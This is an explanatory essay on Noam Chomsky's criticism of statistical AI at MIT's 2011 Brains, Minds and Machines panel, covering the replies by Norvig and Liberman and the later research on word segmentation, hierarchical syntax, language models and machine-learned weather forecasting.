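# Noam Chomsky's criticism of statistical AI at MIT's 2011 Brains, Minds and Machines symposium

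## The MIT panel and the question Chomsky was asked

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky began to treat grammar as a computational system in the speaker's mind. On 3 May 2011, at a panel for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the shift in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science towards learning from large amounts of data. Chomsky answered that statistical work on language succeeds when researchers combine it with known properties of language. Otherwise, he said, its success amounts to "approximating unanalyzed data", which he did not think any science had counted as success before. He spoke for a few minutes at the end of a long session. Journalists reported a few lines of his answer, and Peter Norvig, director of research at Google, wrote a long essay in reply.

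### The panel

The panel opened "Brains, Minds and Machines", a three-day symposium and the last of six that MIT held for the anniversary. The linguist Irene Heim, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum organised the symposium. MIT also used the occasion to launch the Intelligence Initiative, a research programme that aimed to "answer the cosmic question of just how intelligence works", according to its web site, as quoted in MIT News' *Of minds and machines*. The evening session was called "The Golden Age", meaning the 1950s and 1960s. The official programme, copied by a Korean cognitive science blog in *mit 150 bmm* (2011), lists Pinker as moderator and Norvig on two panels later in the week. The student newspaper, The Tech, gave the location as room 26-100 in *Events* (2011). Poggio introduced the room to the audience as a typical gritty MIT classroom.

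Six people spoke for about ten minutes each. Chomsky spoke after Sydney Brenner, a Nobel laureate in biology who had helped to discover the genetic code, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Emilio Bizzi, who studied how the nervous system controls movement, spoke next, followed by Barbara Partee, who had helped to give linguistics a formal theory of meaning, and Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for many years.

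Poggio spoke before any of them and set the theme. According to InfiniteMIT's transcript, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, he listed recent successes: the chess computer Deep Blue, Google search, the gesture-reading Kinect, the Mobileye system that lets cars see, and Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Each performs at human level in a narrow domain, he said, but none is intelligent. He called the questions of how the brain produces intelligence and how to build an intelligent machine "still wide open". He proposed a new round of basic research joining computer science to neuroscience and cognitive science. He gave academic work on AI and machine learning much of the credit for the systems on his list, so he was not attacking statistics.

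Some speakers were gloomier. Minsky complained that robotics had made good progress in the 1960s and 1970s but that "something went wrong" afterwards. Partee was fairly sure that the most successful search engines did no formal analysis of meaning, and she supposed that nobody should call a use of language intelligent without it. Winston jokingly offered to simulate Minsky's account of the last twenty years of progress in AI, said "here it is", and then declared the simulation finished.

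Winston traced the trouble to the 1980s, when AI proved useful and commerce distracted the field. The Cold War ended, and sponsors who had funded long-range science began to want short-term goals and demonstrations. Worst of all, in his view, was the "mechanistic Balkanization" of AI, in which researchers regrouped around mechanisms instead of problems. Neural networks, genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by a process modelled on natural selection) and probabilistic inference now had separate conferences. People who meet to discuss a mechanism tend to pick problems it can handle and neglect the fundamental ones. Universities had also begun to advertise jobs by mechanism.

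Chomsky was not the only critic on the panel, though Winston's complaint was somewhat different. He objected to the way the field organises itself, and he criticised genetic algorithms as much as probability. The panel was also not a fair sample of opinion, because MIT had invited its members to talk about a golden age in which they had been the leading figures. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, remarked that Minsky's story was "exactly the opposite of the general view" in related fields. Most researchers in those fields believed that the logic-based AI of the 1960s and 1970s had got bogged down, and that practical progress resumed in the 1980s, when the field turned to statistics.

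### Statistical, probabilistic, Markov and Bayesian models

The dispute involves several terms that are easy to confuse. A statistical model is a mathematical model whose form or parameters are fitted to data. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to outcomes instead of giving one fixed answer. Most statistical models of language are also probabilistic, but a model can be either without being the other. Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation, which is statistical because physicists estimate the gravitational constant from measurements that contain error, but not probabilistic because it yields exactly one force for two given masses at a given distance. Conversely, a model that assumes a die is fair and gives each face a probability of one sixth is probabilistic but not statistical, because nothing in it is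 fitted to data.

A Markov model predicts the next word or sound from a fixed number of preceding ones. If "the" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, followed 20 times by "dog" and 5 times by "fog", a Markov model with a memory of one word gives "dog" a probability of 0.02 after "the", and "fog" a probability of 0.005. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives a probability for the whole sentence, so this is a simple language model, one that assigns probabilities to strings of words. The number of probabilities grows quickly. Norvig calculates that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a memory of two words, the model has a quadrillion of them (100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000). Many of those sequences will never appear in the data, so engineers use a technique called smoothing to give them a small nonzero probability.

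A Bayesian model starts with probabilities for rival hypotheses and revises them as data come in. For example, a listener might hear "the" and then a blurred word that could be "dog" or "fog". Based on the counts above, the initial odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "dog". If the blurred sound is twice as likely when the speaker says "fog" as when the speaker says "dog", the odds fall to 4 to 2, and the probability of "dog" drops from four fifths to two thirds. The same arithmetic works when the hypotheses are whole grammars instead of single words, so a Bayesian model can contain a great deal of linguistic structure or none.

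By 2011, statistical methods were in everyday use. Google and Microsoft offered translation services that relied on correlations between words in large collections of bilingual text, with no knowledge of grammar or meaning. Brian Hayes, who described these services in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), got a correct English translation of a French proverb about a scalded cat. Programs also transcribed voicemail, but answering questions in ordinary language was harder. Watson had won a quiz show, but Hayes found most of the available systems frustrating.

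Chomsky's own tradition instead uses generative grammars. A generative grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that produces all of a language's infinitely many sentences and nothing else. In its classic form it has no probabilities. Chomsky holds that the grammars of particular languages rest on a universal grammar, his term for the inborn properties that all human languages share. Pinker, introducing him, gave the usual reason for believing in it: children acquire a first language astonishingly fast and without formal instruction, which suggests that they are born with the abstract principles. Chomsky warned the audience that universal grammar is often misread as requiring every language to show the same surface patterns. The shared principles belong to the internal system, he said, and in theory that system could be very rich even if no descriptive generalisation held across all languages.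 He had spent much of his ten minutes on one such principle, which he illustrated with a question about eagles that fly.

### Pinker's question

When the six had finished, Pinker had about fifteen minutes left. He asked Brenner one question, then put another to "both Noam and Marvin". He thought this second question was on the minds of many people in the room, and some had emailed him versions of it. He described a narrative in which the new direction of AI and cognitive science makes "a great deal more use of probabilistic information" gathered from enormous amounts of experience. His examples were neural networks (large sets of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training), Bayesian models, and machine learning applied to intelligence. Probabilities, he said, "don't play a big role" in the classic work of the golden age or in many models since, including generative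 grammar and models of semantic memory.

Pinker also named the models of Poggio and Tenenbaum, but the two transcripts punctuate this passage differently. In MIT's version, their work seems to belong to the classic period. The closer transcript, Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, ends the sentence after their names, which makes their models examples of the new trend. That reading must be right, because Poggio ran a centre for computational learning and the contrast makes no sense otherwise. Pinker was inviting Chomsky to judge the work of two of the symposium's three organisers.

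His exact question is less clear, because he never finished it. He began a sentence about the narrative that the field's future lies in "massive amounts of statistical information via learning", broke off, and told Chomsky to complete it. By then, "probabilistic" had become "statistical". The question also covered all of AI and cognitive science, but Chomsky began his reply with "statistical models" and "linguistic problems". He located the notion of success he disliked in "computational cognitive science", a field that tries to explain minds. He did not mention translation services or any other product.

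The reply took up the rest of the session, though Chomsky said there was no time to go into details. Pinker then closed the event with "tremendous regret", leaving the audience with Winston's impression of what Minsky would have said. Minsky never answered, and the nearest thing to an answer is a note that Mike Travers, a former student of his, sent to Liberman afterwards. Travers grouped Minsky with Chomsky on this question, as people interested in the structure and rules of the mind. On that view, statistics can be a useful tool, a way for the mind to derive structure from experience, but it cannot be the centre of the subject. These are Travers's words, but they fit what Minsky said about robotics that evening.

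### What Chomsky had said in 1957 and 1969

Chomsky's reply would not have surprised anyone who knew his early work. His first book, *Syntactic Structures* (1957), contains two arguments on the subject. The better known one compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse. A statistical model of grammaticality would then have to reject both as equally remote from English. Yet any speaker recognises only the first as grammatical, reads it with normal intonation but the second like a list, and finds the first much easier to remember. Chomsky concluded that probabilistic models offer "no particular insight" into some basic problems of syntax.

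The other argument is about Markov processes, which Chomsky defined a little more broadly than above, as machines with a finite number of internal states that produce a sentence from left to right, one word at each change of state. The machine's current state is its only record of what came before. English sentences can contain pairs of words that depend on each other at a distance, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", and a speaker can put one pair inside another: "If either the train is late or the road is closed, then we wait." The grammar sets no limit on this nesting, so some sentences will have more open pairs than the machine can track, however many states it has. Chomsky therefore argued that no such machine can produce all and only the sentences of English. A maximum depth could be imposed, but the resulting grammar would be too complex to be useful.

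Probability plays no part in that second argument. Chomsky noted that one can attach probabilities to the changes of state, but did not pursue this because he was studying grammatical structure, not statistical structure. Lightfoot, in his *Introduction* to a later edition, adds that the book began as notes for undergraduate classes. It introduced Markov processes because the students did not know them, and the aim was to show that much richer systems fail as well. Chomsky was more generous in a footnote than in his conclusion, writing that once a linguist has the grammar of a language, probabilistic models of how people use it "can be quite rewarding". He did not rule out a closer link between statistics and syntax, but knew of no proposal without obvious flaws.

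In a 1969 essay he was blunter, calling the notion "probability of a sentence" "an entirely useless one". Norvig quotes this as an objection to probabilistic models of language, which it is as worded, but Chomsky was arguing at the time with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described language in terms of dispositions to verbal behaviour. Chomsky took such dispositions to be a set of probabilities for utterances in given circumstances. He objected that the probability of his producing a particular English sentence is, on empirical grounds, indistinguishable from that of his producing a Japanese one. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) protested that Chomsky had forgotten the circumstances. Nobody defines solubility as the chance that a thing will dissolve regardless of whether it is in water, and the dispositions that interested Quine were those of a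 person who has just been asked to assent to or dissent from a sentence.

### The two claims of 2011

In 2011 Chomsky conceded "some successes, but a lot of failures", and he made two claims about the successes. One, about method, was that all the successes he knew of combined statistical analysis with universal grammar or other fundamental properties of language. His example was how a listener finds the words in continuous speech. This claim, which he qualified with "to my knowledge", is empirical, so a good counterexample would weaken it.

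Chomsky said work that ignores the structure of language succeeds only in "a very odd sense of success", in that it approximates unanalyzed data, meaning raw records of behaviour in which nobody has separated the contributing causes. He illustrated this with imaginary video studies of bees and of the view from his office window. He granted that such models can predict well, even better than the scientists in the field, so a more accurate model would not refute his claim.

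## Chomsky's claim that statistics works only when joined to the structure of language

Chomsky repeated his claim about method at the end of his answer, saying that he knows of no successes that leave out the properties of language, according to Language Log's transcript. The claim is vaguer than it sounds, because he mentioned universal grammar and "fundamental properties of language" together, as if they were the same thing. If he meant inborn knowledge specific to language, the claim is strong and evidence could easily count against it, but if he meant any assumption about how language is built, hardly any working system could contradict it. How well his own example, word segmentation, supports the claim depends on which he meant.

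### Finding words in continuous speech

Speakers do not pause between words, so an infant has to work out where each word begins and ends. One old idea is that syllables inside a word predict each other better than syllables on either side of a word boundary do. Gambell and Yang's *Word Segmentation* (2005) gives the usual formula, in which the transitional probability from syllable A to syllable B is the number of times B follows A divided by the number of times A occurs.

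Suppose a language has only three words, "nolubi", "tafeko" and "sidumo", and someone says 900 words in random order without pausing. Each word occurs about 300 times. "Lu" always follows "no", so the transitional probability from "no" to "lu" is 1. After "bi" a new word starts, and "ta" follows only about 100 times out of 300, a probability of one third. The probabilities in "nolubitafeko" are 1, 1, 1/3, 1, 1, and the learner puts a word boundary between "bi" and "ta", where the probability drops.

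Chomsky told the audience that he had written about this method in 1955 and assumed that it worked. Infants can do something like it. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of an artificial language made of three-syllable words, and the infants picked out the words. Later studies, some of them by Aslin and Newport, found the same ability in tamarin monkeys and in people looking at visual patterns. Some psychologists took this as a challenge to universal grammar, because the ability seemed to be general rather than specific to language, but Saffran and her colleagues were more cautious.

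The linguist Charles Yang, who had taken his doctorate in computer science at MIT, tried the method on real English in *Universal Grammar, statistics or both?* (2004). He used transcripts of adults talking to children, which contained 226,178 words. He looked up the pronunciations in a dictionary, grouped the sounds into syllables and removed the spaces between words. A program then calculated the transitional probabilities and put a word boundary wherever they dipped. The program had some unfair advantages, such as perfect syllables and a test on the same speech it had already counted. Even so, only 41.6% of the words it proposed were correct (its precision), and it found only 23.3% of the words the adults had spoken (its recall).

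Adults mostly use short words with children, and a one-syllable word is followed by another one 85% of the time. The method cannot find both boundaries in "big bad wolf", because it marks a boundary only where the probability between syllables is lower than in the gaps on either side, and two neighbouring gaps cannot each be lower than the other. More data would not fix this, and Gambell and Yang also found that the probabilities had mostly settled after about 100,000 syllables.

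Yang then gave the program one fact about words: each has at most one main stress. Gambell and Yang illustrate it with the first audience of *Star Wars*, who could hear that "chewbacca" was one word and "darthvader" was two. With this rule, the program puts a boundary between any two adjacent stressed syllables, and looks for dips only where unstressed syllables lie between two stressed ones. Precision rose to 73.5% and recall to 71.2%, which is the improvement Chomsky reported.

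Chomsky did not mention Gambell and Yang's next program, which kept the stress rule but dropped the transitional probabilities. It stored the words it found and used them to find others, so once it had stored "big" it could extract "snake" from "bigsnake". When stress and stored words did not determine where a boundary fell, one version skipped that stretch and another guessed at random.

| Gambell and Yang's programs | Precision | Recall |
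|---|---|---|
| Transitional probabilities alone | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Transitional probabilities and stress rule | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Stress rule and memory, skipping unclear cases | 85.9% | 89.9% |
| Stress rule and memory, guessing unclear cases | 95.9% | 93.4% |

So the two best programs do not use transitional probabilities. Chomsky presented this work as an example of statistics succeeding with the help of structure, but it is at least as good an example of structure making those statistics unnecessary. Yang thought infants might not use dips in transitional probability to segment real speech. Children's mistakes suggest that they do use remembered words to segment it, as when a child who knows "a" hears "adult" and says "two dults". One weakness of the programs is that they took every stress from a dictionary, while people often drop stresses in casual speech. But when Lignos and Yang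 later tested a similar learner with less stress information and an unreliable memory, its combined score for precision and recall fell only from 86.69% to 85.05%.

Chomsky's summary, that the method "basically gives syllables", does not match Yang's paper. The program started with syllables, and its usual mistake was to join short words together. Its precision and recall imply that it output only about 56 words for every 100 spoken, with roughly two syllables in each. The transcripts contain 263,660 syllables, only 37,482 more than the number of words, so at least 188,696 of the words have one syllable. A program that treated every syllable as a word would therefore have had a precision of at least 71% and a recall of at least 83%, which is far better than the dips alone and somewhat better overall than the dips with the stress rule. Chomsky may have been thinking of a version that tracks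 single sounds, which is how he described the 1955 idea, but Yang did not test that version.

He also mentioned a study "still in press" by Aslin and others, including someone the transcript calls "Shookla". This was probably an experiment that Mohinish Shukla, Katherine White and Aslin published in 2011. They found that six-month-olds could pick a new word out of continuous speech and connect it with an object they saw, but only if the word lined up with the edge of a prosodic phrase, a stretch of speech with its own melody. The experiment supports Chomsky better than Yang's programs do, because the infants seem to have used both statistical and prosodic information.

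### Segmentation without a stress rule

Gambell and Yang's own review of earlier work included a possible counterexample. The best program before theirs, which Michael Brent published in 1999, had precision and recall between 70% and 80%. It had no stress rule and worked from single sounds, searching for the vocabulary that gave the best overall account of the speech. Gambell and Yang accepted the score but objected that no infant could do so much computation. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of how infants learn, but it does not show that the method fails.

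Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson took a similar approach in 2009 with a Bayesian model. Their starting probabilities came from a Dirichlet process, which favours reusing a limited set of items. *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* (2025) explains that one setting controls the expected number of different words, and a base distribution sets the expected result of the process. The model works from single sounds, without syllables or stress. When it treated each word as independent of the previous one, its combined score was about 54%, and it tended to run common pairs of words together. Letting each word depend on the previous one raised the score to about 72%. According to Doyle and Levy (2013), Gambell and Yang's memory program does worse than a Bayesian model unless it has an extra rule about where boundaries fall.

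The model assumes that speech consists of words that people reuse. Chomsky could call that a fundamental property of language, but a learner could make the same assumption about any sequence built from repeated parts, so it is hardly universal grammar. If he meant the strong version of his claim, these models count against it.

The second half of Yang's paper has a clearer example of the combination Chomsky recommended. Yang supposes that a child is born with several possible grammars and tries them out at random. Whenever a grammar fits a sentence, the child becomes more likely to use it again. English-speaking children often leave out subjects, as in "Tickles me", and Yang proposes that they are still sometimes using a grammar like that of Chinese, which lets speakers drop the subject in some sentences but not in others. One English-speaking boy, Adam, followed the same pattern. He dropped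 the subject in only 6 of 215 questions about an object ("Who hit?"), and 114 of the 120 questions in which he did drop it were of the "Where going?" type. Yang's explanation uses both innate options and gradual learning. Others have continued in this direction, which Pearl (2021) calls the "Universal Grammar + statistics" approach in *Theory and predictions for the development of morphology and syntax*.

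### Eagles that fly

In his prepared talk, Chomsky had given a harder case for statistics. In the question "Can eagles that fly swim?", "can" goes with the main verb, "swim", although "fly" is closer. "Fly" is inside a smaller clause that describes the eagles. Linguists call this structure dependence because the rule depends on how the sentence is built from phrases, not on the order of the words. Chomsky pointed out that a rule based on counting words would be much simpler to compute. Whether eagles that are flying swim is a sensible question, but structure dependence prevents people from asking it as "Are eagles that flying swim?"

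In InfiniteMIT's transcript, Chomsky's own explanation is that the brain's internal system for language has hierarchy but no word order, and that order is added only when people need to speak or sign. As evidence, he cited a group in Milan that taught people invented languages. Some of the rules put the negative word third in the sentence, and the brain's language areas did not respond normally to rules of this kind. He said that a "substantial industry" had tried to explain structure dependence computationally, and that he did not think it had made any progress.

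The argument that structure dependence must be inborn relies on how rarely children hear the sentences that would teach it. They would need questions like "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" to learn that the first "is" in "The boy who is smiling is happy" stays in place. Julie Legate and Yang estimated that such questions make up between 0.045% and 0.068% of the sentences in two collections of speech to children. Yet children of three to five form them correctly and do not seem to say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" However, another study found that six- and seven-year-olds sometimes say things like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?"

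Some of the computational work failed in the way Chomsky suggested. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained a simple model on pairs of neighbouring words, and it chose the correct question in 96 of 100 test pairs. Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues later found that it relied mostly on the pair "who is", which is common because people ask questions like "Who is that?" When Kam's group marked the "who" of relative clauses as a different word, the model did worse.

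Perfors, Tenenbaum (an organiser of the MIT symposium) and Regier took a more serious approach in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (2010). They asked whether a learner who can represent grammars with and without hierarchical phrases, and initially prefers neither, would choose the hierarchical kind. Their data came from what adults said to a child named Adam. They replaced each word with its part of speech and removed ungrammatical and very complicated sentences, which left 2,336 different sentence patterns.

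The learner scores each grammar by multiplying two probabilities, one that is higher for simpler grammars and one that is higher for grammars that make the observed sentences more likely. A list of all 2,336 patterns fits the data perfectly but is very complicated, while a grammar that allows any word after any other is simple but fits very poorly. Perfors and colleagues compared two types of grammar between these extremes. Context-free grammars can put a phrase such as "the boy who is smiling" in different places in a sentence, while regular grammars build sentences only in one direction.

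With only the 8 most common patterns, the list scored highest. With 37 or 67, the grammar that allows anything did. From 268 patterns upwards, a context-free grammar scored highest. On the full set, the best hand-written context-free grammar was more than 10^43 times as probable as the best hand-written regular grammar, and it needed 120 rules rather than 169. The context-free grammar could also handle the critical questions about boys who are smiling, even though the data contained none.

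This impressive result depends on some of the researchers' choices. They gave the learner the parts of speech and wrote most of the grammars themselves instead of making the learner discover them. When they counted every repetition of a sentence separately, a grammar without hierarchical phrases came out ahead. The hierarchical grammar did best again once they added a memory for whole sentences, which let the model handle repeated phrases like "How's it going?" separately.

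Chomsky and three colleagues replied in the same year as the panel, in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011). They welcomed the evidence against regular grammars but argued that it does not answer the original question, because a language can have hierarchical phrases and still have a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front. Perfors and colleagues had assumed that any reasonable learner who knew about phrases would also form rules that refer to them. Berwick and colleagues called this inference fallacious, as the learner never had to choose between the two kinds of rule. They suggested giving it that choice, and said they did not know which it would choose.

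They also wanted to explain why sentences lack certain meanings. People understand "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" as a question about whether the hiker who lost was kept walking in circles. They do not understand it as a question about whether the hiker who was lost kept walking in circles, although that would make much more sense. A grammar that only separates grammatical strings of words from ungrammatical ones cannot explain this.

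I think hierarchy and structure dependence are different, and Perfors and colleagues did say that they were not trying to explain this particular rule. But their work does not fit Chomsky's description of statistics "without any concern" for the structure of language. Their learner chooses between types of grammar that Chomsky studied in the 1950s. It combines statistics with structure, as he recommended, but does not assume that a preference for hierarchy is inborn.

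Chomsky criticized this kind of work again that October. *Remarks by Noam Chomsky in London* (Pullum, 2011) reports that he told a seminar that Bayesian learning from raw data had produced "zero results". Geoffrey Pullum, a linguist and a critic of Chomsky, replied that Bayes' theorem had at least taught linguists that missing evidence can be informative. If a child hears thousands of sentences that could have ended in a contracted verb, such as "she's" for "she is", and none of them does, this is evidence that the grammar forbids such endings. A child can therefore sometimes learn what is ungrammatical without being corrected or having an inborn rule.

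### Language models and impossible languages

Large language models now handle questions like the one about eagles without any built-in grammar, which makes them the clearest counterexample to the claim that statistics works only with structure added. But they learn from far more text than any child hears, so researchers have trained smaller models to see what models can learn from more realistic data.

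The results are mixed. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two types of neural network on transcripts of speech to children. The networks became good at predicting the text, but when they had to form questions, their answers fitted an incorrect rule based on word order better than the correct hierarchical rule. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on small artificial datasets that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers trained to predict the next word consistently generalised hierarchically, while those trained on other tasks often did not. Hierarchical generalisation also tended to appear where a hierarchical grammar was the simplest explanation of the data, which is close to what Perfors and colleagues had proposed.

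Chomsky has since put more weight on a different objection, that these models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2, a small and fairly old language model, on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Another placed a marker for singular or plural exactly four words after the verb, a counting rule similar to those in the Milan experiment. GPT-2 learned normal English more efficiently than the impossible versions, although the difference was much smaller for the counting rule than for random shuffling.

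Two studies from 2025 extended the test beyond English, with results less favourable to the models. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages and found that GPT-2 mostly did better on a real language than on its impossible counterparts, but the results for real and impossible languages overlapped when each was taken as a group. Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider set of alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible languages equally easily. At best, this kind of model has a weak bias towards the languages that humans can learn.

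A supporter of Chomsky can also say that learning a pattern does not explain why human languages have it. Even if a model always got the eagles example right, it might have done equally well on a language where "can" goes with the nearest verb, and then its success would not explain why no such language exists. Chomsky's idea that the internal system has no word order at least offers a reason. It is fair to ask a theory of the human mind for such an explanation, but his claim about method was only that statistical work needs the structure of language to succeed.

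## Chomsky's claim that approximating data is not scientific success

Chomsky also claimed that defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data" was "novel in the history of science".

### Bees and the view from an office window

One of his two imaginary video studies was about bees. Bee scientists run complicated experiments to study how bees communicate, such as making them fly to an island to see whether they leave a scent trail. Suppose somebody instead filmed a great many swarms and ran statistics on the film. According to Language Log's transcript, Chomsky expected this to predict the next swarm better than bee scientists could, and to improve with more film. He said the bee scientists wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to make that kind of prediction.

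Chomsky's other example was physics, where researchers study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which do not exist in nature. He imagined instead filming what happens outside his office window, with leaves flying about, and analysing the film statistically. He granted that this method would predict what happens next far better than anybody in the physics department could.

The motion of a leaf in the film depends on gravity, the wind and the leaf's shape. On the imaginary plane, only gravity and the slope matter, so a physicist can work out that the ball's speed increases steadily with time. The same reasoning then applies to falling stones and eventually to planets, which are not in the film.

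The argument can be set out like this:

1. With enough recordings and statistics, one can predict behaviour well, even better than the scientists who study it.
2. Scientists could work this way and do not, because they are looking for principles.
3. So the prediction of unanalyzed data is not what science has meant by success, and people who call it success are using a new notion.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Scientists who want principles may also count a good prediction as a success, especially since they usually check principles by their predictions. A notion of success could also be new without being bad.

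Chomsky had used both examples seven months earlier, on 4 October 2010, in a lecture to the North East Linguistic Society (NELS 41). Mark Liberman recorded the lecture and quoted part of it in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. In that passage, which is mainly about method, Chomsky said that physics rests on observations, but not of "things in their natural state", and that every experiment is an abstraction that depends on a theory. He said only that the film of bees would give "some prediction". At MIT he conceded that it would predict better than the scientists, which made his argument clearer but also easier to test.

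Liberman remembered Chomsky using a similar analogy in the early 1970s, decades before the symposium, when he compared linguistic fieldwork to cataloguing every blade of grass on the lawn outside his office.

### How bee scientists work

Liberman's reply separates the goals of science from its methods, which Chomsky had conflated. He agreed that explanation is the key motive of science, but pointed out that some predictions matter in themselves, such as those about climate change, asteroid strikes or inflation, and that predictions also test whether a theory is correct. He thought Chomsky was wrong about the methods scientists use to study bees.

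Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on bees, distrusted elaborate apparatus. He took up the subject because a distinguished scientist had tested bees in a laboratory and concluded that they were colour-blind, which was hard to believe for anyone who had watched them among flowers. His student Martin Lindauer mapped flights in the open in detail and compiled the 25-day life of a single bee from daily records of how long it spent on each task.

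In 2005 J. R. Riley and colleagues used radar to follow bees that had watched a "waggle dance", in which a returning bee signals the direction and distance of food. They had to glue a transponder to each bee and tracked only 17. Liberman suspected that bee scientists would be very happy to have thousands or millions of such tracks. He thought too little data had held the field back in the middle of the 20th century.

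This is good evidence about methods, but weaker evidence against what Chomsky said about goals. Lindauer sorted the bee's time into tasks, and Riley's group wanted to know how accurately bees turn a dance into a flight. Liberman himself wrote that nobody compiled such observations for their own sake. Bee scientists do collect masses of observations from nature, but they collect them to explain something.

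The dance also suggests that the concession about prediction was too generous. Because von Frisch worked out the code, anyone who watches a dance can predict roughly where the other bees will fly, even if the food is in a new place. A statistical model would have to extract the same code from the film to predict as well. Liberman also doubted that video could track bees over thousands of metres of mountain meadow.

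### Kepler, galaxies and two journals

The first comment on Liberman's post gave the example of Johannes Kepler, who used Tycho Brahe's decades of planetary records to work out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Kepler's laws predicted the planets' positions very well, but Newton explained them with his law of gravitation only later in the century. Scientists count Kepler's laws as a great success, so science has valued accurate prediction without an explanation for at least 400 years.

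Chomsky could reply that Kepler analyzed his data. Kepler had to correct Brahe's observations for the Earth's motion, and he reduced a huge set of positions to three short laws. He also looked for a physical cause and supposed that the sun somehow drove the planets around. So Kepler is a strong counterexample to the idea that science has never prized prediction, but a weaker one to Chomsky's narrower claim about unanalyzed data.

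Liberman's example from physics was a 1981 survey of 2,400 galaxies, which he called a "massive corpus of galaxies swarming around". Astronomers cannot experiment on galaxies, and in this case their observations came before the explanation. The survey gave an early hint that galaxies lie in long filaments separated by enormous voids, and it led to a collaboration that won the 2011 Gruber Cosmology Prize.

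Norvig tried to settle the question by reading the titles and abstracts in one issue each of *Science* and *Cell* and looking at the 2010 Nobel prizes in science. He judged all of them to be more about "accurately modeling the world" than about "providing insight", although he thought they all had some theoretical insight too. He warned that the task was ill-defined and that he might be biased, and he invited readers to try it themselves. He had considered hiring neutral judges online, but was told that the questions would probably be too hard for them.

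The bigger problem is Norvig's choice of categories. The one abstract he quotes is about a chlorine-treated transparent electrode for organic light-emitting diodes. It reports figures such as an efficiency of 54% and explains nothing very deep, but it describes a controlled experiment, which is what Chomsky thinks scientists should be doing. The 2010 Nobel prizes went to work on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), a way of joining carbon atoms using palladium, and in vitro fertilisation, rather than to models fitted to raw records.

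Norvig's survey shows that scientists value facts and techniques, which Chomsky's contrast largely excludes, as well as principles. But the survey does not show that scientists count approximating unanalyzed data as success, because Norvig replaced that phrase with the much broader "accurately modeling the world".

### What Chomsky told Katz in 2012

Chomsky later partly withdrew his claim that the approach was new. Yarden Katz interviewed him at MIT for The Atlantic, which published the conversation in November 2012 as *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. Chomsky called the approximation of unanalyzed data "sort of a new approach, not totally", and said that there had been things like it in the past and that large memories and fast processors had accelerated it. This correction is sensible and does little to weaken his objection, which never depended on the approach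 being new.

Katz then suggested a compromise, in which the mind contains rich rules and probability theory connects them to noisy data. Chomsky answered that nothing was wrong with probability theory or statistics, and that the question was what people use them for. He doubted that there was much point in modelling the noise. A newborn baby hears a confusion of sounds and somehow picks out the parts that belong to language. An ape can do roughly the same statistical analysis, he said, but cannot do this. This suggests that babies have something apes lack, but it does not show that babies learn without statistics.

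Katz asked Chomsky about medicine, where biologists compare sick people with healthy ones and use statistics to find the differences, which looks a lot like what Chomsky objected to. He replied that biologists do this at an advanced stage, when they already understand the organ well enough to know what to compare. This position is milder than the one he took at MIT because it allows statistical work on messy data once a science is mature, though he thought cognitive science was still "pre-Galilean".

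Chomsky also gave a new example, weather forecasting. A forecaster could start by assuming that tomorrow's weather here will probably be like yesterday's in Cleveland, add the position of the sun and a few other assumptions, and get a pretty good forecast by repeatedly correcting the probabilities with Bayesian methods. But Chomsky said meteorologists don't work like this, because they want to understand how the weather works. He said those two aims reflect "two different concepts of what success means". In the same way, he thought, a model could approximate the whole archive of the *Wall Street Journal* ever more closely without helping us understand anything about language.

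In 2012 meteorologists got their best predictions from physics, so understanding and prediction went together, and the weather was not a good example of statistics beating science. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* that weather services have relied since the middle of the 20th century on computer models that solve the equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere.

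### Weather forecasts learned from past weather

This has since changed. On 25 February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into daily operation beside its physics-based model. The AIFS is a machine-learning model trained on past weather data. Every six hours it takes in data on the current atmosphere and predicts the weather for the following days. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy.

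The data had already been analyzed, though. ECMWF uses its physics-based system to combine an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations into a description of the current atmosphere. The AIFS also learned from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by running old observations through a physics-based model. Florence Rabier, the centre's Director-General, wrote in *EarthCARE and the AIFS Single* that the AIFS "still depends on traditional weather forecasting" for both reasons.

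Newer systems depend on it less. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe a Google model that takes in raw satellite images every hour, but it too starts partly from physics-based analyses. They report the most accurate probabilistic forecasts so far for the medium range, up to 15 days ahead.

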